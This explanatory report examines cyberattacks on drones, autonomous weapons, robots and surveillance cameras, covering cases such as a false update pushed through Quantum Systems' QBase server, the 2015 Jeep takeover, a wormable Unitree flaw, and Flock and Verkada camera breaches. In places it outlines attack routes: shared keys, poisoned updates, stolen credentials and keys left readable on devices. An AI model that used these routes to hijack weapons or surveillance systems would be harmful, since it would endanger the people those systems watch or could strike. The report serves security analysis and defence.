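An attacker who hijacks the detector may also be able to steer the drone, depending on how the designers connected the onboard computer that runs it to the flight controller. If the onboard computer can only send suggestions, and the flight controller enforces limits on altitude and area, the attacker can't use the detector to fly the drone into a building outside those limits. If the flight controller carries out every command, taking over the onboard computer amounts to taking over the aircraft. Drones that follow targets by themselves must give the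 onboard computer at least some influence over flight.

An enemy can also recover a crashed drone and may find the model's weights, recordings and the secret key for the command link. If all 500 drones in a fleet share one key, one crash exposes the other 499 until the operator changes the key. Separate keys and encrypted storage limit the loss to one aircraft, but the operator then has to manage 500 keys.

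### The ground control station

The ground control station is often an ordinary laptop or tablet, which an attacker can infect by email from anywhere in the world. This gives the attacker the flight plans, the recordings and possibly the ability to command the drone. Message signing doesn't block the attacker's commands, because the infected laptop holds the key and signs them just as it signs the operator's.

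One campaign seems to target these computers and the offices around them. 24 Канал's *Хакери атакують ланцюг поставок дронів для України* (2026), citing the site Cyberpress, describes emails sent to Ukrainian defence and procurement bodies since February 2026. The emails imitate documents from the drone company Besomar and include a file that looks like a PDF guide to setting up drones. Opening it starts a hidden process that downloads three malicious programs to map the network, evade antivirus software, steal data and give the attackers control. The article names no confirmed victim. It points to Russian intelligence because of the choice of targets, but warns that hackers can easily fake surface clues such as a document's language.

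A ground station used only to fly drones, with no email or web browsing, is much harder to infect. But operators in the field often have one laptop for everything, and even a dedicated station has to receive updates from outside.

### The false update from Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems, based near Munich, sells drones to the German, Spanish and Dutch armed forces and supplies Ukraine. Its QBase software plans flights, changes missions in progress and replays them afterwards, as Sacra's *QBase Creates Platform Lock-in for Drone Fleets* describes. In late October 2026 somebody used the company's distribution of QBase to attack its customers.

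The company has confirmed only part of this account. Kyiv Independent's *Cyberattack hits German drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine in late October, company confirms* (2026) reports in English on a statement of 12 November, in which the company said that "hostile actors" had attacked its systems in late October, that its security team had contained the attack, and that its drones remained safe to use. It did not name the attackers. It was investigating with the German authorities and thought that companies supporting Ukraine were targeted because their work mattered to customers' security.

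The *Financial Times*, which broke the story, also cited unnamed sources. According to a summary by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, two of them said that the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, had suspended its use of Quantum Systems' drones as a precaution, and that this had kept the company out of a recent exercise. A third said the company had told customers that a malicious update file had gone out through the QBase update server. Quantum Systems told the newspaper that "the fleet is operational" and declined to discuss individual customers.

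RMF24's *Flota niemieckiej armii była uziemiona. Cyberatak na producenta dronów* (2026) relays the German magazine *Der Spiegel*'s account of the attack. Intruders entered the company network and put a program disguised as a QBase update on internal servers. Those servers sent it to the servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers, not directly to the drones. Staff there noticed an update that nobody had scheduled. The Bundeswehr then temporarily grounded all its Quantum Systems products. The affected software plans flights for the Vector reconnaissance drone, which the Bundeswehr flies under the name Falke.

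РБК-Украина's *Хакеры проникли в сети Quantum Systems* (2026), also citing *Der Spiegel*, adds that Germany's military counterintelligence service, domestic intelligence service and federal cybersecurity office are investigating. The defence ministry declined to comment on the reported suspension, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Drohnenhersteller Quantum Systems meldet Cyberangriff*. The claim that the drones were grounded therefore rests on two news organisations' sources, and the many articles that repeat it don't add confirmation.

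Accounts also differ on who raised the alarm. *Der Spiegel* credits the customers, while TecnoAndroid's *Quantum Systems, attacco hacker ai droni tedeschi tramite QBase* reports that the alarm came from inside the company. TecnoAndroid adds that it is unclear how many customers installed the update. TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* reports that the malware did not reach the aircraft but could have let infected installations receive unauthorised instructions. Its headline describes the attack as having failed, which is true of the aircraft, as far as anyone has reported. However, the attackers did get a false update onto military servers, and the precaution took a fleet out of service for a time.

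If *Der Spiegel*'s account is right, the false update was noticed because no release was planned at the time. An attacker who altered the next planned release instead might have gone unnoticed. None of these reports specifies whether the false file carried a valid signature. Without one, customers' servers should have rejected it automatically. If the signature was valid, the intruders had reached the signing key or the process that uses it. That would be much worse, because the company would have to replace the key on every installation before customers could trust its updates again.

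No one has publicly proved who carried out the attack. ETV Bharat's *German Drone Maker Supplying Ukraine Reports Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Russia is suspected but consistently denies involvement in such incidents. The method was also used in 2017, when a false update to Ukrainian accounting software infected computers in at least 65 countries. According to RMF24, investigators blamed Russian military intelligence for that attack. This is consistent with the current suspicion of Russia, but other attackers can use the same method.

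### CubePilot and the stolen web address

The Australian company CubePilot makes autopilots for aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles. Most of its customers are civilian, but it publicly supports Ukraine, as Defence Connect's *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after ‘security incident’* notes.

On 24 July 2026 an attacker took control of CubePilot's DNS settings, which direct visitors to the right computers. SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* reports that the attacker could redirect traffic and obtained certificates for all the company's web addresses. Browsers use certificates to check that a site is genuine, so visitors to a fake CubePilot page would have seen no warning. The attacker may have received passwords entered that day.

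CubePilot regained control the same day, had the certificates revoked and took its services offline. It told customers not to install firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it had finished its checks. It considered earlier downloads safe.

TecnoAndroid notes that the attack could have been used to deliver malicious updates, but nobody has confirmed that the attacker offered altered firmware or that any drone flew with it. No group had claimed responsibility when Cyber Daily reported the incident, and the company's support for Ukraine is at most a possible motive. The attacker showed that they could get between the company and its customers for part of a day. Signing firmware with a key kept away from the website would still let customers detect a substituted file in that situation.

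### What the war has shown

Attacks on drone makers and their software have occurred on both sides of the Russia-Ukraine war, though the evidence is stronger for some of their effects than for others.

The best-supported case is the 2025 attack on "1001", Russian firmware that adapts consumer drones for military use. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that hackers breached the servers that distribute it, showed false messages on operators' terminals and disabled the system. The developers admitted this, and they had little reason to invent it. They also said that the firmware was intact and the risk of hidden code "extremely low", but this claim served their interests, and they still advised operators to disconnect their terminals. Almost 200,000 Russian drones had the firmware by March 2025, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack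 compromises Russian war drone firmware developer*. Those drones could presumably still fly, so the attack is only proven to have disrupted converting and updating more drones.

The attack on Gaskar Group, a Russian drone maker, in July 2025 is less certain. The Record's *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier* reports that two volunteer hacker groups claimed to have destroyed terabytes of technical data, and that Ukrainian military intelligence confirmed its involvement. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian hackers say they compromised a major Russian drone company* puts the claimed total at 47 terabytes, including 10 terabytes of backups. Gaskar reportedly denied that the attack had worked. The hackers published some of the company's information, which supports their claim to have got in but doesn't show that they destroyed the rest or stopped production.

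There is even less public evidence of malware inside the drones themselves. In spring 2025, Russian social media posts, picked up by *Forbes* and others, claimed that some captured Ukrainian drones contained code that could damage a computer's USB port, block reprogramming or expose whoever reused the drone. This is technically plausible, and an army that expects the enemy to salvage its drones has a reason to do it. But the claim came from the Russian side, without a published analysis of the code that outsiders could check.

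### The trade between radio links and autonomy

Heavy jamming has pushed designers towards drones that need no radio link. Quantum Systems had to adapt its Vector drones rapidly to jamming on the front line in Ukraine, Euromaidan Press reports, citing *Spiegel*. A drone can operate without the link in several ways, each of which relies on something else.

| How the drone finds its way | What a jammer can do | What the drone relies on |
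|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers by radio | Cut the commands or the video | The link, its keys and the ground station |
| A pilot steers through an optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone | Nothing to the link | An unbroken fibre and the ground station |
| It follows a stored route by satellite | Remove its position, while a spoofer can shift it | Satellite signals and the stored route |
| Its cameras and onboard models navigate and find targets | Nothing while it flies by itself | Its code, models and updates, and a clear view |

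Camera navigation removes two of the easiest ways to interfere with a drone in flight, but an attacker can still alter its model or navigation program before take-off. The drone then flies with that change, possibly with no pilot watching. If the link is working, an operator who sees the drone turn the wrong way can take over or call it back.

Suppose an army flies 100 drones a day and jammers defeat 30 of them, causing 10,950 losses or failed flights a year. Now suppose an autonomous model fails only 5 times a day, but a malicious update grounds the whole fleet for 20 days. The army then loses 1,725 flights on the other 345 days and 2,000 during the grounding, or 3,725 in total. Autonomy is still much better on average, but the attacker might be able to time the grounding to coincide with an offensive.

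For an army under constant jamming, autonomy is therefore probably worth the added dependence on onboard software, provided that the army protects its update process as carefully as its aircraft. The case is weaker for a police force or a company inspecting power lines, which seldom meets a jammer and gains a lot from being able to intervene. Designers can also keep an authenticated link for supervision while ensuring that the drone can finish or abandon its flight safely if the link is jammed. They must still decide what the drone may do while nobody can reach it. The more it may do, the more an attacker gains from having changed its software beforehand.

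## What could a successful attack on autonomous machines cause?

An attack on a drone or robot might put it out of use for a day, or it might kill people on the wrong side of a border. There is less evidence for the more serious harms, so the table starts with the best-documented harm.

| Harm | Strongest example | What the example is |
|---|---|---|
| The owner stops or recalls a whole fleet on suspicion | Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million cars in 2015; the German army reportedly grounded its Quantum Systems drones in 2026 | Official records for the recall, unnamed sources for the grounding |
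| Loss of a machine or its data | Militants in Iraq recorded video from American Predator drones | A real interception, which gave no control over the aircraft |
| False reconnaissance | Inflatable tanks fooled German analysts in 1944; a Flock camera failed to log a patterned car in 2026 | A wartime decoy and a demonstration, both without a break-in |
| Crash | False satellite signals nearly crashed a helicopter in 2012; a hacked Jeep ended up in a ditch in 2015 | Demonstrations by researchers |
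| Attack on the wrong target | American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003 | Accidents with no attacker |
| Escalation between states | A Soviet warning system reported American missiles in 1983 | A false alarm with no attacker |

The last two rows show that such harms are possible, but not that an enemy could bring them about on purpose.

The first harm an attacker can cause is distrust, which doesn't require controlling any machine. Once an owner finds one bad update, every drone that runs the same software is suspect.

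### One flaw in a thousand drones

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. About 10 will fail in a typical year. Twenty or more would fail only about once in 300 years, and the chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year is effectively zero.

Now suppose the drones never fail individually, but all run the same program, and an enemy has a 1% chance each year of exploiting a flaw in it that disables them all. The average loss is still 10 drones a year (1% of 1,000), but the army loses all 1,000 about once every 100 years and none in the other years. When one fault or attack makes many units fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

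A good record gives little reassurance about this danger. If the drones failed independently, the army could learn the failure rate by counting a year's losses. But the shared flaw makes them all fail at once, and the army has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without losing any.

The army could instead buy 500 drones each of two models with unrelated software. If each model has an independent 1% risk, the average loss stays at 10 drones. The chance of losing the whole fleet falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least half of it roughly doubles, to 2%. An army that can still fight with 500 drones should probably accept that trade. However, different products often contain the same software libraries. If a shared component accounts for a tenth of each model's risk, the chance of losing the whole fleet rises to about 1 in 900.

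Common-cause failures also happen without an attack. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had missed the problem. Scharre's source is a retired general's television interview, so details are limited.

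An attacker can use a shared flaw only against the machines they can reach. If the enemy can reach only 40 of the 1,000 drones, the worst loss is 40. Two civilian cases show the importance of access.

### The Jeep of 2015

In July 2015, *Wired* described a test drive in which two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, wirelessly took over a Jeep Cherokee. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, they entered through the touch-screen entertainment system, cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes. The Jeep ended up in a ditch beside the highway.

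Researchers had been sending commands into cars' internal networks since 2010, but critics objected that this required physical access to the car. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, answered the objection by attacking an ordinary 2014 Jeep remotely. They claimed control of only "some aspects" of the vehicle. Above about 5 miles an hour, its safety systems blocked remote commands to turn the steering wheel or slam on the brakes. The pair presented a way around this limit in 2016. The maker replied that they had shown no new way to gain remote access, and that its fixes would have prevented a remote attack, which they disputed.

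The weakness was in the car's radio, which had a communications port that accepted commands without checking who sent them. According to a chronology by FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, an outside tester found this in January 2014. The company began improving new cars that July, but it did not release the fix for 2013 and 2014 models until 16 July 2015, five days before the *Wired* article.

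To attack from a distance, a hacker needed access to Sprint's mobile network, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. Sprint could therefore block such attacks, and it closed off the port on 22 or 23 July (the regulator and the company give different dates). Owners didn't have to do anything.

Updating the cars themselves took much longer. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked for a recall, and Fiat Chrysler agreed but denied that the flaw was legally a defect. By its October 2015 report, the company had repaired 537,305 of about 1.42 million vehicles, or 38%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016). By July 2016 the figure was 80%. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows about 19,000 vehicles still without the repair after two years. The shared flaw exposed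 all the cars at once, but the carrier could protect them from remote attack almost as quickly because they all used its network. An army whose drones all connect through one server might be able to protect them in the same way, provided that the attacker doesn't control the server.

The demonstration, which the researchers had arranged in advance, showed that someone could interfere with a moving car from far away. It did not show an attack on many cars at once. Fiat Chrysler knew of no real intrusion, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) listed no complaints, crashes or injuries in the regulator's own records. This lack of reports is weaker evidence against real attacks than it looks, because a driver whose brakes fail will usually report faulty brakes rather than hacking.

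### The Unitree robots of 2025

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. It was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw let an attacker take complete control of the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1.

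One of the underlying mistakes was a cryptographic key written into the software, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-60250* (2025). One robot could therefore expose all the others, as in a drone fleet with one shared key. In *CVE-2025-35027*, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates a related flaw in the same four models 7.3 (high severity).

The researchers warned that the flaw was "wormable". An infected robot could find and infect other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range, and each of those could do the same, with no person involved.

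How far a worm spreads depends on how many new robots each infected one infects before somebody cleans it. If the average is one half, an outbreak that starts with one robot will infect about two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...). If the average is two, it may spread to every robot in range. Bluetooth typically reaches some tens of metres, so a warehouse with 50 of these robots is in much more danger than 50 households with one each.

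The disclosure is good evidence that one flaw gave complete control of several robot models. The researchers judged that the flaw would also let an attack spread from robot to robot, but they did not document an outbreak among customers' robots. The flaws were still in Unitree's firmware on 20 September 2025, but later versions may have fixed them.

### What changes when the machines carry weapons

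According to Defense One (2015), a flaw could ground a modern fighter aircraft, while a flaw in an autonomous system might let an enemy take control of it. Scharre's study explains why that would be worse. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets itself, using criteria people set in advance. The damage it could do before anyone stopped it depends on its explosives, its range, how fast it attacks, and how long people take to notice the fault and intervene.

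Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same program to find enemy radars. Two of them exist, but the drones were hypothetical when he wrote.

| Weapon | What a person chooses | What it could hit if the program misidentifies targets |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | A particular radar | One wrong target close to where the person aimed |
| Harpy, a flying munition that can search for more than two and a half hours | An area | One wrong target anywhere in that area |
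| A drone that asks permission | Each target | One wrong target for each mistaken approval |
| A drone that doesn't ask | An area to patrol | A wrong target for every missile it carries |

An army has to multiply the last column by the number of identical weapons in the air, because they will all have the same flaw. If 100 drones of the last type carry four missiles each, one flaw could cause 400 wrong strikes. Human soldiers also make terrible mistakes, but Scharre argues that thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at once. A soldier might also ignore a radio order to attack his own side, while a weapon does what it is programmed to do.

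Scharre wrote about weapons that he said mostly did not exist yet, so his evidence comes from accidents with other automated systems. The two most relevant involved the Patriot, an American air-defence system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, the computer classified an allied Tornado jet as a missile, the electronic friend-or-foe check failed, and the crew trusted the computer and authorised the shot. In the other, interference probably created a false missile track. The crew made the battery ready while it was in automatic mode, and it fired a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

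The two jets made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign. But with 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 allied flights, the system had millions of opportunities for a mistake. Scharre's main point is that the crews stopped the batteries after each accident. If nobody had been able to observe or stop the system, it might have gone on firing at friendly aircraft.

In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, Peter Eckersley warned that shared code may let an attacker who can seize one drone or artillery piece with automated targeting seize all of them. People far from a weapon may also take longer to notice that an enemy controls it, and may be unable to reach an off-switch. He advised militaries that, for the near future, they should not use machine learning to select targets or control weapons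 fire.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) describes a possible worst case in which an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons leads to large-scale friendly fire or attacks on civilians. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, the maker of a security robot guarantees that it is "hack-proof", but criminals infect the computer of the woman who manages it and steal her password. In another, an assassin buys a cleaning robot of the brand a ministry uses and hides a bomb in it. The scenarios illustrate what could happen and are not forecasts.

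These three works are not three independent judgements. Scharre and Eckersley are both among the 2018 report's 26 authors, and its passage about the weapons server cites Scharre's study.

### Four steps from break-in to strike

To turn an armed machine on its owner, an attacker has to gain access to it, control it effectively, make it select the wrong target, and avoid or deceive the people who might stop it.

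The evidence is strongest that attackers can gain access. Attackers reportedly put a false update on the German army's servers, though nobody has reported that it reached an aircraft. There are also many flaws to exploit. Scharre cites an estimate that rigorous testing can cut errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at that rate it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would be of no use to an attacker.

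Taking control of a machine is harder than breaking into it. Miller and Valasek could break into the Jeep's radio well before they could overcome the limit on steering at speed. A weapon may have separate electronics for arming and firing, which an attacker would also have to understand, probably without a copy to practise on. Capturing a drone would give the attacker a copy, but the rest of the fleet may use different keys or newer software.

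The targets an attacker can choose depend on which parts of the drone they can alter, what it was built to attack and where it is. Giving a drone false coordinates is probably simpler than altering the model that recognises vehicles. A Harpy, which attacks radars, can't be sent after infantry, and a hijacked drone deep in enemy territory may have no friendly target in range. An attacker who only wants to crash the drone doesn't need to choose a target.

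Human checks work best when people have time and a reason for doubt. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computer report of five American missiles. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm. An attacker would try to make a false alarm more plausible. Human approval did not prevent the Patriot crew from mistakenly shooting down the Tornado.

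The steps of an attack are not independent, because an intruder on the ground control station may be able to send commands, change the target list and alter the operator's screen from the same computer. Suppose, using invented figures, that access has a 20% chance of success and each of the three later steps then has an 80% chance. The attack would succeed about 10% of the time, compared with 0.16% if all four steps were independent and each had a 20% chance. An army reduces the chance of success most by keeping these functions on separate systems.

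### Why an enemy might not bother

In its 2018 report *AI and Autonomy in War*, the US defence research organisation CNA found that common fears about AI weapons either did not match the technology of the time or ignored the larger process, with other checks, in which armed forces use weapons. It judged the risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire from the feared problems to be low. The objection about technology is weaker now because AI has advanced a great deal since 2018. The objection about process still holds, but it weakens if designers remove checks to make weapons faster or to let them work without a radio link.

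An army also has cheaper ways to stop drones. In a hypothetical case, a $10,000 jammer that stops 50 drones before the enemy destroys it costs $200 per drone. An exploit that costs $2 million to develop would have to stop 10,000 drones to match that. The same comparison applies to any exploit that works only until the enemy patches the flaw. Shooting a drone down also leaves no doubt that it has stopped working. Hacking makes more sense against expensive aircraft, or when disabling a whole fleet on a particular day is worth a lot.

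Military command links are often encrypted and authenticated, which blocks the simple takeovers that worked on the Parrot toy drone. An attacker then has to compromise the ground station or the maker's software updates. Eckersley accepts that physical and other protections can make attacks require a lot of resources, but he expects states and some other groups to commit them when the potential gain is large enough.

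A takeover may also be brief or local. CubePilot recovered its web addresses on the day it lost them, and a Bluetooth attack can only reach nearby robots. But even a short takeover of an armed machine can do permanent harm. Eckersley notes that financial and communications networks can generally recover from cascading failures, while the damage done by a weapons system may be irreversible.

### Hack, malfunction or order

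Suppose one country's drone crosses a border at night and destroys a neighbour's guard post, killing several soldiers. The neighbour's radar track and the wreckage could look the same whether a commander ordered the strike, the navigation failed, or a hacker sent the drone there.

Most of the evidence that would distinguish these possibilities is in the drone's memory, which the explosion may have destroyed, and in the logs of its ground station. The owner holds the logs and has a motive to alter them. An intruder may also have erased his traces, so even an honest owner might not know what happened.

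Investigations are slow even when nobody is hiding anything. Scharre recounts that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. Thirteen years after the Patriot accidents, Army investigators still could not explain why the second missile had tracked the F/A-18. The stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones lost nearly 10% in minutes, left detailed records, and US regulators first traced it to an automated sale. Five years later, the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a regulator's head of enforcement said his conduct was at least significantly responsible for the crash.

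A denial does little to help the neighbour decide whether the strike was deliberate. Suppose its government puts the chance at 30%. An innocent owner will certainly deny ordering the strike, but a guilty one would too, perhaps 95% of the time. After the denial, the estimate falls only to 29%. Scharre makes the same point about 1983. The Soviets could have called Washington on the hotline, but an American government that had launched missiles would not have admitted it.

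Riskier gestures are more informative. If an innocent owner would ground its drones and open its logs to inspectors 80% of the time, and a guilty one 20%, then doing so would lower the estimated probability of guilt to about 10%. But grounding a fleet in a crisis leaves the owner exposed, and the logs may contain military secrets, so an innocent owner may refuse.

A third country might exploit this uncertainty by hacking one rival's drone to attack another. Brundage and colleagues expect AI to make attacks harder to trace, and note that a government that knows who was responsible may keep quiet to protect its sources. In a milder real case, outsiders still can't tell whether the RQ-170 drone downed in Iran was hijacked or malfunctioned.

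Neither country went to war over the RQ-170. Governments can often let an ambiguous incident pass, but they need time to do so. Scharre and Eckersley both worry about automated systems on opposing sides that react to each other faster than people can follow. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two armies have no outside authority to halt them.

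There is therefore little direct evidence that hacked machines could cause an accidental war. The case for the risk rests on analogies with the flash crash and on near misses such as Petrov's in 1983, in which no attacker took part. Nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. The risk depends heavily on whether governments let machines respond to an apparent attack without human approval, because then nobody would be able to question the alarm as Petrov did.

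## How are surveillance systems hacked, and what can the attacker do with them?

A hacked street camera can help an attacker find a target for a hijacked weapon. Breaking into a surveillance system lets the attacker see its pictures and sometimes change what it records, while the printed patterns described earlier only hide a person or car from a camera's software.

A surveillance network consists of cameras, a recorder or company servers that store the footage, software that searches it, and staff who log in to the system. An attacker can enter through any of these. A hacked camera may show only a single street, while one staff password may give access to thousands of cameras.

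### Open feeds, weak passwords and old firmware

Attackers can watch some cameras without breaking in. If a shopkeeper connects a camera to the internet to check the till from his phone, and sets no password or keeps the factory one, strangers can watch too. They can find the camera easily because online services constantly scan the internet and list the devices that respond. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent. Israel hacked it*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in the *Los Angeles Times*, describes how the security engineer Paul Marrapese discovered in 2019 that he could get into millions of cameras from his home office. A scan in 2026 found nearly 3 million unprotected feeds, almost 2,000 of them in Iran.

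Analysts estimate that the world has more than 1 billion security cameras, so those feeds are about 0.3% of the total. The share at risk is presumably larger, because many other cameras have a guessable password or firmware with a known flaw. In September 2021 Hikvision, a large Chinese camera maker, fixed a flaw (CVE-2021-36260) that let anyone who could reach a camera over the network run commands on it without logging in. Nearly a year later the security company Cyfirma still found more than 80,000 unpatched Hikvision cameras on the internet.

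Owners rarely notice an intruder who only watches, but a poultry farmer in northern Israel did in 2026, because the language setting of the camera above his chicken coop had changed to Arabic. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that the camera had a view of Israeli security activity near the Lebanese border. Israel's National Cyber Directorate confirmed the hack, helped the farmer secure the camera, and had him point it elsewhere.

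Professional operators leave feeds open too. Flock, the American company whose plate reader failed to log the patterned Toyota, also sells Condor cameras, which follow people instead of cars. According to 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, in late 2025 anyone could access the live video, 30 days of recordings and the administrators' control panel of at least 60 Condors. A reporter stood under one in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone without entering a password. In Georgia, one exposed camera zoomed in on a man on rollerblades, and another filmed him minutes later further along the path.

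Flock's security chief, Castaldo (2026), blames a mobile phone carrier in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity* for moving a small number of cameras from a private network to the public one. He says outsiders couldn't control the cameras or alter recordings, but 404 Media reports that they could change settings. He also argues that a viewer would see no more than someone standing under the camera. That is a weak defence, because a passer-by can't watch a playground from another country or look back over the past month. Flock has since added a login to the control panel.

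### Stolen passwords and insiders

Attackers can log in to a surveillance system with a police officer's stolen password instead of hacking its cameras. These passwords often come from infostealers, malware that copies the passwords saved on an infected computer and sends them to criminals. US Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the Federal Trade Commission that infostealers had taken passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts (Wyden, 2025). 404 Media's *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections* reports finding government users' Flock credentials in infostealer data. A researcher also found what looked like Flock accounts for sale on a Russian-language crime forum, though none of this evidence proves that a buyer used one.

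A Flock password stolen from a small-town detective could let an attacker see where a driver had been in several states. Flock reportedly has contracts with more than 5,000 police departments, and about 75% of its police customers have joined a national lookup tool that lets them search one another's cameras. The network records billions of vehicle scans a month.

Multi-factor authentication reduces this risk because users must give a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key. According to Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?*, Flock offered it but did not require it until August 2026, and said that 3% of its police customers had declined to turn it on. If Flock had 5,000 police customers, about 150 departments had declined, and many of them presumably had access to the shared database.

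Requiring a second proof of identity doesn't stop misuse by someone who is entitled to log in. Fortune (2026) reports that police in Florida arrested an officer who had looked up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times in under two years. Officers also share their logins. A detective in Palos Heights, Illinois, confirmed that members of a federal drug task force commonly used his.

Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* describes dozens of documented cases in which police tracked partners, former partners and others. Flock says its audit features revealed 15 incidents of abuse. Engadget says in most cases the victims found out by looking up their own number plates on independent websites. If Engadget is right, there are probably more cases than those known, because most people never check.

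Insiders can also open networks that have no internet connection. Marrapese calls people "kind of the weakest link" for that reason.

### Verkada, 2021

The American company Verkada sells cameras that customers manage through its servers. In March 2021 hackers got into a server that its support staff used to maintain many customers' cameras at once. There they found credentials that let them bypass the normal login, including two-factor authentication. They claimed access to about 150,000 cameras in hospitals, schools, jails and companies, including Tesla. One of the hackers said they wanted to expose how widespread surveillance was and how easy it was to break into.

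Verkada said the intruders had viewed images from only a small share of its customers. This and the hackers' account can both be true, because the hackers alerted the press and lost access within days. A spy would have kept the break-in secret to keep access. The FTC later accused Verkada of poor security, and a 2024 settlement required it to set up a proper security programme. The settlement also included a $2.95 million penalty for the company's marketing emails.

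Central control also helps defenders. Flock can update all its cameras without involving its customers, whereas many of the cameras that Marrapese's scan found will never get a patch. A central platform therefore replaces many small, lasting risks with a rare but very large one, much as a shared program does in a drone fleet.

### A Flock camera in strangers' hands

Street cameras hang in public places, so an attacker can steal one. Flock argued for more than a year that this hardly mattered.

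In early 2025 the security researcher Jon Gaines told Flock Safety about flaws in its devices, including passwords written into the software. Flock's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025) rated the flaws as low severity and said that someone who got hold of a device "would still not be able to gain access to footage", because pictures stayed on it only briefly. Gaines published a paper of his findings in November. According to Jalopnik, he had bought a second-hand camera and could install any program on it after a procedure that took less than 30 seconds.

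Flock Safety (2025) replied the next day that an attacker would need both the device and detailed knowledge of its hardware. In March 2026 Castaldo called the findings "legitimate" but said the camera had never gone to a customer or received the normal updates, which would have fixed the known problems. This was a fair objection, since a test on an unused camera is weak evidence about cameras in use.

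*Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reported on 16 September 2026 that a group calling itself stegan0gram had taken down a Flock camera from above a road, copied nearly all its data and shared the files with journalists. The camera ran a version of Android, the phone operating system. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) explains that several sections of its storage were unencrypted, and one of them held a key to another section containing much of the camera's video and still pictures. Encrypting that section gave little protection because the key could be read from the same device.

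TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the camera's most sensitive storage stayed locked and that the readable clips lasted one or two seconds each. The camera's logs covered about 21 days and recorded roughly 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles, or about 32 per vehicle. The software also detected people, but the investigators found no sign of active face recognition.

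The clips are hard to reconcile with Flock's claim that pictures stay on its cameras only briefly. Judging by the logs, about 2,400 vehicles passed the camera each day. At one clip per vehicle, the 27,321 clips would cover more than 11 days of traffic, though a vehicle might trigger several clips or none. The logs also contained more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save pictures when the storage was full, so perhaps the camera wasn't deleting old files properly.

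Flock responded that removing its cameras is illegal, that nobody had reported the problem through its official channel, and that it lacked the detail to assess the claims. A week later, Castaldo (2026) wrote in *Flock Security Testing 2026* that the security firm Bishop Fox had found 36 issues in Flock's products and that Flock had fixed 24. His list by severity accounts for only 28 of the 36. One fix added Secure Boot, which lets only approved software start, to older cameras. Castaldo says this stops thieves from reading pictures on stolen devices. Secure Boot should block an altered operating system, but it wouldn't by itself protect a key that someone could read directly from the storage chip.

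The stolen camera did not give the hackers access to Flock's servers. TechSpot describes no remote breach, and Sinkewicz (2026), in *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive*, cites a former Secret Service cybercrime expert who agrees. Flock's broader claim that its information has never leaked is doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *Flock seeks to have security researchers' map of Flock cameras taken down* reports that in November 2025 the researcher Joshua Michael obtained an access token without logging in and used it to download a database of camera locations. His map lists 335,701 of them. The database held no footage, but it would help anyone choosing a camera to steal or a road to avoid.

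### Tehran, 2021 to 2026

Tehran's cameras were known to be vulnerable by 2021, when an Iranian exile group leaked footage of abuses in the city's Evin prison. In 2022 another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the capital and posted gigabytes of video and internal data on Telegram. Both groups wanted publicity, so the government had clear warning that outsiders could get in.

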